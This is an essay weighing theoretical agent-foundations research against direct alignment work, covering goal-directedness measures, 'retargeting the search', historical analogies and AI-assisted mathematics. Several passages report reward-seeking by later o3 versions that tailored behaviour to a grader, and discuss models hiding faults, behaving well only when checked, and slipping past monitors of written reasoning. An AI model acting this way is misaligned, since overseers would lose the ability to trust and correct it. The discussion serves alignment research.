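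A quantity that depends on the frame of reference, such as velocity, can still obey laws if there are rules for converting it between frames. Research on goal-directedness already has a few rules for how a result changes with the researcher's choices. MEG stays the same if someone doubles every utility or adds a constant to all of them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. Kenton and colleagues show that if a researcher leaves an agent's real goal out of the model, the method will label that goal's immediate causes as goals instead. These rules cover only special cases, and no rule yet converts a score on one measure into a score on another.

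Hallgren goes further than Abel and colleagues and treats different kinds of agent as modelling strategies. Evolutionary biologists, for example, model antibiotic-resistant bacteria as following simple strategies that spread when they succeed. A behavioural economist might model the same bacteria as players who reason about one another's moves. In Hallgren's view, each model is a compact description suited to the predictions its field needs to make, rather than a discovery about what kind of agent a bacterium really is.

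In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the triangle heads for one balloon, then changes course and goes to another. The device hypothesis scores 64.5, an agent with one fixed goal scores 92.1, and an agent that can switch goals scores 30.3, where lower is again better. An observer who had considered only agents with fixed goals would have called the triangle a device. But anyone who compares the same three models on the same path will get the same scores, so Hallgren's view is compatible with a science of agents, provided that researchers state which models they compared.

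### Organisms and machines

None of the papers that introduced the three formal measures tested a living thing, and the mice in their examples are hypothetical. Bourrat and Barron's relocation test applies only to living things, but Orseau and colleagues' method could in principle work on both organisms and AI systems, because it needs only a record of behaviour and a list of possible rules and goals. It might well give a borderline result for the tracks of swimming *E. coli*, since the rule "tumble less when the concentration is rising" is about as simple as the goal "reach a high concentration".

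Some experiments on animals and AI systems already have similar designs. Everitt and colleagues counted how many measurements a model took before stopping when each was less useful than the last. Psychologists use a similar test in which people have to do more work for each successive reward. However, language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, so persistence isn't always a sign of motivation.

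The closest parallel is between Højmark and colleagues' experiment and Adams and Dickinson's work with rats. Both teams changed what the subject had learned about an outcome, then checked whether its behaviour changed to match. But longer training made the rats less sensitive to the outcome, while later versions of o3 were more sensitive to what they believed the grader would reward. This may be because the rats repeated one action for one reward, while o3 trained on many different tasks, where no fixed habit would work for long. Researchers could test this by training rats on varied tasks, or a small network on just one.

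## Whether this science would serve alignment better than direct work

Højmark and colleagues tested whether particular AI models were seeking reward, and they got an answer without a general theory of agents. Their experiment is direct alignment research, which trains, tests or inspects AI systems to make them safer. Most technical alignment work is of this kind. A few researchers think direct research will fail on the most capable systems unless someone first works out what agents and their concepts are.

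### The case for theory first

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that ordinary engineering works well mainly in fields whose foundations people already understand, because theory rules out most of the designs an engineer would otherwise have to try. *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth's fullest statement of the argument, gives the example of engineers in 1600 who want to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible. It would be faster to test materials and work out how structures carry loads, leaving the tower itself until near the end, than to build a series of ever-taller towers.

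Wentworth mentions that Galileo got one such calculation wrong. In 1638 Galileo published a theory of the load that breaks a beam sticking out of a wall. He assumed that the beam pivots about its lower edge and that every fibre pulls equally hard. These assumptions imply that a beam of width b and depth h, made of a material that breaks at stress σ, can withstand a bending moment of at most σbh²/2. The modern formula for an elastic beam gives σbh²/6. Galileo was right that doubling the depth makes the beam four times as strong, but he overestimated the strength threefold. Tests on small beams can reveal this mistake without a tower having to collapse.

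Theory also helps people measure what they mean to measure. Suppose a designer wants to stop a device's radio emissions from revealing a secret signal, and so ensures that the two have zero correlation. If the signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the emission is its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can still tell whether the signal is 0, and so learns 0.92 of its 1.58 bits. If the designer had required zero mutual information instead, the eavesdropper would learn nothing about the signal from the emissions.

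Wentworth wants equally dependable definitions of terms such as "goal" and "concept". They don't have to be exact. If a scoring rule is never wrong by more than 1 point, the option with the highest score is at most 2 points worse than the best one. A rule that is roughly right in familiar cases but badly wrong elsewhere is dangerous, because a capable system looking for high scores will tend to find the cases where it is wrong.

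Trial and error can't always correct such a rule. It works on problems that people notice, but training an AI system on human approval rewards it for hiding its faults. Developers will fix the visible problems anyway, so Wentworth thinks extra effort does the most good on the hidden ones. He estimated about a 10% chance that ordinary training and repeated correction would be enough.

Wentworth also tries not to depend on a single plan, so he looks for problems that would obstruct many different ones. He thinks the main problem is understanding abstraction. For example, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, often treat single neurons or directions in a network's activity as its units of meaning, but then find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that they chose the units for convenience, and that a theory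 of abstraction would identify better ones.

### From theory to "retargeting the search"

Wentworth hopes to eventually prove that certain structures inside any trained or evolved system come to match the natural abstractions in its surroundings. Researchers could then use the theorem to find a network's concepts and translate them into human ones. The last step of the plan, "retargeting the search", comes from his post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*.

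A car's navigation system uses the same route-finding procedure for every destination, so the driver can redirect it by changing the destination. Wentworth assumes that capable AI systems will contain a general search procedure like this, and that they will have concepts similar to ours. If so, researchers could align a system in three steps.

1. Find its internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
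2. Find the search procedure and the place that holds its current target.
3. Write the chosen concept into that place.

The robot that points its camera at the ceiling to get a clean picture would then use the same skill to look for ways to get a clean floor.

Wentworth himself raised several problems. Researchers would still have to choose the target, and giving a superintelligent system a slightly wrong one could be disastrous. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in a system's own concepts than "human values". Researchers would probably also have to repeat the procedure throughout training, to avoid applying it only after the system had become dangerous.

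A commenter on the post doubted that capable systems will search this way. A computer that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares only ten, most of the computation goes into generating those ten, and changing the target might not change how it generates them. Another commenter cited the chess program Stockfish, whose stored endgame positions would be useless for the goal of owning as many pawns as possible.

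Wentworth replied that general methods can produce shortcuts for any goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to every destination. He also pointed out that people take on new goals all the time. One man's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Such examples show that people can accept new goals, but not that a brain keeps its goal in one place where it can be replaced. The theorems about world models don't establish this for AI systems either, since the agent in them receives its goal from outside.

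The first commenter also preferred methods that still do some good when the tools are poor. In AI debate, for example, two systems criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. Even a crude tool might let one debater point out that the other was thinking about how to make a pathogen, but it would be too crude for retargeting a search. Wentworth's answer, in effect, is that partial understanding helps with other plans too, because researchers who understand more know which failures to look for. That is plausible, but it means the case for his research doesn't depend on this plan working.

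### Can theorists do without experiments?

Wentworth and Lorell check their mathematics against ordinary physical systems, which should contain abstractions if abstractions are natural. One test case is a rigid object that a simulation represents in several different ways. When an idea seems workable, they can usually program a simple test within days.

One such test used biologists' equations for how *E. coli* swims toward food. Wentworth searched the equations for a simple probabilistic model, on the theory that an agent should contain one. The results were extremely unstable because his definition left far too much open. He concluded that people rely on further constraints, missing from his definition, when they see something as an agent. He probably would not have learned this without trying the definition on a real system.

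Other tests went less well. The 2022 update to *The Plan* reports that two attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, basically failed. Wentworth noted that when theory gets ahead of practice, it can be a warning that the theory no longer matches reality, though he wasn't yet worried. Around the start of 2024, he and Lorell spent three or four months on an image editor for changing natural latents inside an image-generating network. It didn't work well, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to regard the project as a major mistake.

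Altair sees even less use for experiments. In *Agent foundations* he argues that the agents he worries about don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. He thinks experiments on present models don't address his question, because those models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. Physicists observe a phenomenon and look for its laws, but he thinks AI researchers already know the laws, in the form of learning algorithms and the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what will happen.

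This claim was easier to accept when Altair posted it in August 2025 than it is now. AI agents have since worked on research projects for days with little human help, and later versions of o3 changed their behaviour to suit a grader's apparent preferences. Future systems may still differ in ways that matter, but present ones show at least some of the traits that worry people about future ones.

In a reply under Altair's essay, a critic objects that humans are intelligent and often act like agents, and that anyone can easily test a theory on AI models. If a theory explains nothing about either, people have no reason to trust it about systems nobody has seen. The first powerful AI systems may be as untidy inside as people are. The critic adds that successful armchair theories are easier to remember than failed ones. Many people know Einstein was sure of general relativity before astronomers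 tested it, but few can name the elegant theories that turned out to be wrong.

Another commenter answered with a list of important ideas that came largely from thought, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, the Turing machine, and Leo Szilard's solution to the puzzle of Maxwell's demon. The demon is an imaginary being that seems to defeat the second law of thermodynamics by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Szilard argued in 1929 that it cannot get the information it uses without producing entropy. The commenter added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few great successes can make up for many failures. The critic replied that the listed ideas lasted because scientists went on to compare them with observations.

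Landauer's limit was on the same list, and it supports both sides. Landauer published his argument in 1961, and physicists used it for half a century before an experiment confirmed it in 2012. But he derived it from thermodynamics, which experimenters had been testing for over a hundred years. Theorists of agency have no comparable set of tested laws to start from, so they need observations sooner than he did.

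Altair and his critics disagreed less than it first appeared. Altair said that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that after more than three years he doesn't yet have a theory with claims strong enough to test. Another researcher in the thread reported a small result of the kind the critics had asked for. He had predicted that language models would be fairly good, without extra training, at continuing sequences produced by randomly chosen computer programs, and they were.

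Part of the disagreement is about whether agency follows simple laws. Astronomers who insisted that planets move in circles were wrong, but closer to the truth than anyone who expected no simple law. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, once objected that astronomy is a poor guide to questions such as what makes people happy, where experiments have done better than elegant equations. He has since largely changed his mind and now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

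### Steam engines, computers and quantum algorithms

History includes cases where theory came first and cases where it came much later.

| Technology | Main theory | Working machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Sadi Carnot's limit on efficiency, 1824 | Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine, 1712 |
| Computer | Turing's universal machine, 1936 | First electronic computer to run a stored program, 1948 |
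| Quantum computer | Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers, 1994 | Seven-qubit device that factored 15, 2001 |

Steam engines are the best precedent for direct research. Engineers improved them for more than a century by building, measuring and adjusting, and by 1816 the best engines did over ten times as much work per bushel of coal as Newcomen's. Carnot then asked what limits every heat engine, whatever it is made of. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at T₂, both in kelvin, can turn at most

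1 − T₂/T₁

of the heat into work. With steam at 373 K and a condenser at 293 K, that is about 21%. The formula showed engineers that they needed higher temperatures, and in the 1890s Rudolf Diesel designed his engine with Carnot's theory in mind. So theory was valuable even when it came late, and Carnot might never have asked his question if there had been no engines to think about.

Wentworth could fairly object that when a steam engine's boiler exploded, everyone knew, and engineers could examine the wreckage. But if an AI system behaves well only while people are checking it, they may not find out what is wrong until it is too late to fix it.

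Altair prefers the example of computers, where Turing's theory came 12 years before the machine in the table. Turing was answering a question that the mathematician David Hilbert had asked in 1928, about whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement in formal logic. Altair had thought that Turing wanted to help people build better computers, but readers corrected him. The example therefore shows that theory can be useful before a technology exists, but not that people can deliberately produce a theory they expect to need. Engineers could also make some progress without the theory, since Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s.

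Quantum computing fits Altair's hopes better. Shor and others proved what quantum computers could do when no useful one existed. They could do this because physicists had been testing quantum mechanics since the 1920s and knew exactly which operations such a machine would allow. AI researchers know the learning algorithms just as exactly, but they have no agreed way to tell whether training has produced an agent, or what its goals are.

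Altair's other example is nuclear physics, because the first chain reactions and bombs mostly worked on the first attempt. But Enrico Fermi's team built about 30 smaller piles that could not sustain a chain reaction before they started the first self-sustaining one in December 1942. They used measurements from those piles to work out how large the real one had to be. This resembles testing weaker AI systems before building stronger ones, except that Fermi had an equation that connected the small piles to the large one. Even good theory can leave something out. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

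A few famous cases can't show how often theory succeeds, and the critic's point about selective memory applies to them too. But they do suggest that working without experiments is safest when earlier experiments have established the basic rules. They also suggest that a theory of agents would most need to provide something like Fermi's equation, a rule for predicting a stronger system's behavior from measurements of weaker ones.

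### How the two kinds of research compare so far

Direct research has produced more usable results. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers stop trying to understand a whole network and use simple tools on specific dangers. One such tool is a probe, a small program that detects a particular concept in a network's activity and might reveal a hidden goal. Natural latents have no comparable use yet. The best example of theory guiding experiment is the work on belief states, where researchers used the theory of prediction to derive a fractal before anyone looked for it in a network. That experiment used a toy data source, but without the theory researchers would have had no reason to look for that shape.

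Theory has also taken longer than its supporters hoped. In 2021 Wentworth allowed five years for it, a period that ends in December 2026, whereas direct studies usually take months.

However, the two records are hard to compare because the numbers of people involved are so different. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. By Shallow Review's estimate, at most ten of them worked on natural abstractions. Ten people working for five years would do 50 person-years of work, which the whole technical field does in a month at its 2025 size. Theorists could therefore be as productive per person as other safety researchers and still have produced very little.

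Theory should have an advantage when AI designs change. Wentworth worries that findings about today's networks won't apply to tomorrow's. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning becomes useless if a new model reasons without writing anything down. Theorems don't depend on a particular design, and the geometry that the theory of prediction specifies appeared in four different kinds of network. But researchers still have to check that each new design meets a theorem's assumptions.

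Either kind of research could also make AI systems more capable, which would leave less time to make them safe. In *Intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire says it expects its methods to help models learn from fewer examples and to give developers more control over training. There is no similar evidence about agent foundations, perhaps because so little of it has reached practice. If the theory succeeded, the risk would probably be similar. Someone who understood how agents form goals and plans could use that knowledge to build more capable agents, and a developer who could retarget an AI system's search could direct it toward any goal.

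Some of the most relevant science of selection now comes from people working directly on alignment. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework for how traits spread in training addresses much the same question as Wentworth's selection theorems, and they could test it on real training pipelines, which independent theorists can rarely do. However, Daniel Tan guesses in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science* (May 2026) that AI companies hold a store of such findings that they can't publish because it would reveal how they train their models. If he is right, outside theorists may be spending years on questions that those companies have already answered.

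### When proofs become cheap

In 2026, AI systems began to prove major theorems. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote afterwards that he never expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), the formal proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

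This removes an obstacle for theorists of agency. Two researchers needed about 20 hours to find the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof about natural latents, but a proof checker would have rejected the flawed step at once. Some researchers in the area already rely on AI for their mathematics. For instance, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post about people who act against their own future selves, credits AI with substantial help.

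A proof checker doesn't test whether the definitions are useful, though. By Conant and Ashby's definition, even a window blind nailed shut counts as a model of the weather. Writing the proof of their good regulator theorem in Lean would have made the proof more reliable, but it wouldn't have made the theorem more relevant to brains. If AI systems can prove thousands of theorems about agents, most of those theorems could rest on similarly poor definitions.

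Proofs that take little effort might still help people choose definitions. A theorist could propose a definition of "agent" and ask an AI system for the simplest thing that satisfies it. If the answer is clearly not an agent, such as a blind nailed in place or a patch of snow, the theorist can reject the definition after an afternoon instead of several years. Surviving many such tests would be better evidence for a definition than its author's intuition, though it wouldn't prove the definition right.

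Several mathematicians expect people to keep the job of choosing definitions, at least for a while. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis says the real innovation in his best paper was two definitions, which mattered more than the main theorem. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who said in June that current models lack broader agendas and don't understand why they are solving a problem. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) treats human understanding as the real product of mathematical work and theorems as only what that work leaves behind. Avigad (2026) is more optimistic in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* and thinks the attention to theorem proving has obscured what else AI can do for mathematics.

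*Mathematics Without Mathematicians* takes the opposite view, that AI systems will surpass people in taste as well, so a human who tries to direct them will only get in the way. The events of 2026 make this hard to dismiss, since a year earlier many mathematicians would have denied that AI systems would surpass people at proofs.

The 2026 discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* offers some evidence on how well AI systems choose their own approach. A colleague of Lorell's, evidently Wentworth, reported that language models were most useful to them as an improved search engine. The models could sometimes complete a dense proof by combining known facts, and they had begun to speed up programming a great deal. On anything conceptually new, they produced sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense. Most of this describes models older than Claude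 Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which he was still testing.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days each, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and access to computers for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a six-point scale.

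The agents scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. They handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. But they lacked judgement. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six statistics it had designed, found that none worked, and decided that nothing inside the model could help. When automated reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach.

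One of the failures was in defining a personality trait. An agent measured the trait with a fixed list of words, and the human reviewer called the measure weak and potentially circular. The agent could recognise a bad measure but couldn't replace it. In its own final review, it had raised almost the same objection, asking how such a list could distinguish a wordy style from a change of topic.

This study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they read. The questions were experimental, so the result may not apply to a purely mathematical project. When the study was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways, but AI companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests.

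If these weaknesses last, AI will make both kinds of research easier without clearly favouring either, since it can prove a theorist's conjectures and run an experimenter's experiments. The scarce skill would be deciding what to define and measure, which agent foundations is supposed to provide and direct research also needs. Wentworth makes a related argument against handing alignment research over to AI. He compares people who would do so to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A better expert wouldn't help that client much. This argument is less convincing if AI overcomes these weaknesses, because a sufficiently good expert could explain what the client should have asked for.

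### Who should set the questions?

A middle position is that the field should choose its own questions but be judged partly by whether anyone can use the answers. Turing's work supports letting the field choose, since he took his question from logic, and someone who wanted faster calculating machines in 1936 would probably not have asked it. The failed calculations in the Game of Life and the failed image editor support judging the field by use, since more proofs would not have revealed that those methods didn't work. Wentworth, Lorell and Altair all accept that their research is meant to be used. Wentworth and Lorell have considered turning a successful method into a product, so that customers could show them whether its concepts match human ones.

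It is hard to decide how long to wait for a theory to become useful, and what counts as use. People who insisted on a quick test would have given up on Landauer's limit decades too early, but if funders waited indefinitely, no theory could fail. A reasonable intermediate test is whether the theory predicts something about a trained network that researchers without it would not have predicted. The theory of belief states has passed this test, and researchers could test the theory of natural latents by planting hidden variables in text. If a theory went many years without passing, funders would have good reason to support it less, even if all its theorems were true.

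For now, supporting theory needn't take much away from direct research, since ten more theorists would be less than 2% of the technical field. Wentworth's stronger claim, that even partial progress on the foundations is worth far more than extra effort on anything else, is harder to justify. Because so little of the theory is in use, the claim depends mainly on his argument that trial and error will miss the most dangerous failures. In 2023 he said that he would change strategy substantially only if powerful AI were about 18 to 24 months away.

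No controlled study has compared the science of agency with direct alignment work. Their track records can't replace one, because the two groups have differed greatly in size and pursued different goals. For a small comparison, researchers could train several models to have hidden goals and give them to two teams with equal time and computing power. One team would use a theory of abstraction to decide where in the network to look, and the other would use ordinary probes. The organisers would count the goals each team found, then repeat the contest with a network design new to both teams. If theory carries over better to new designs, the first team's results should decline less in the second round.
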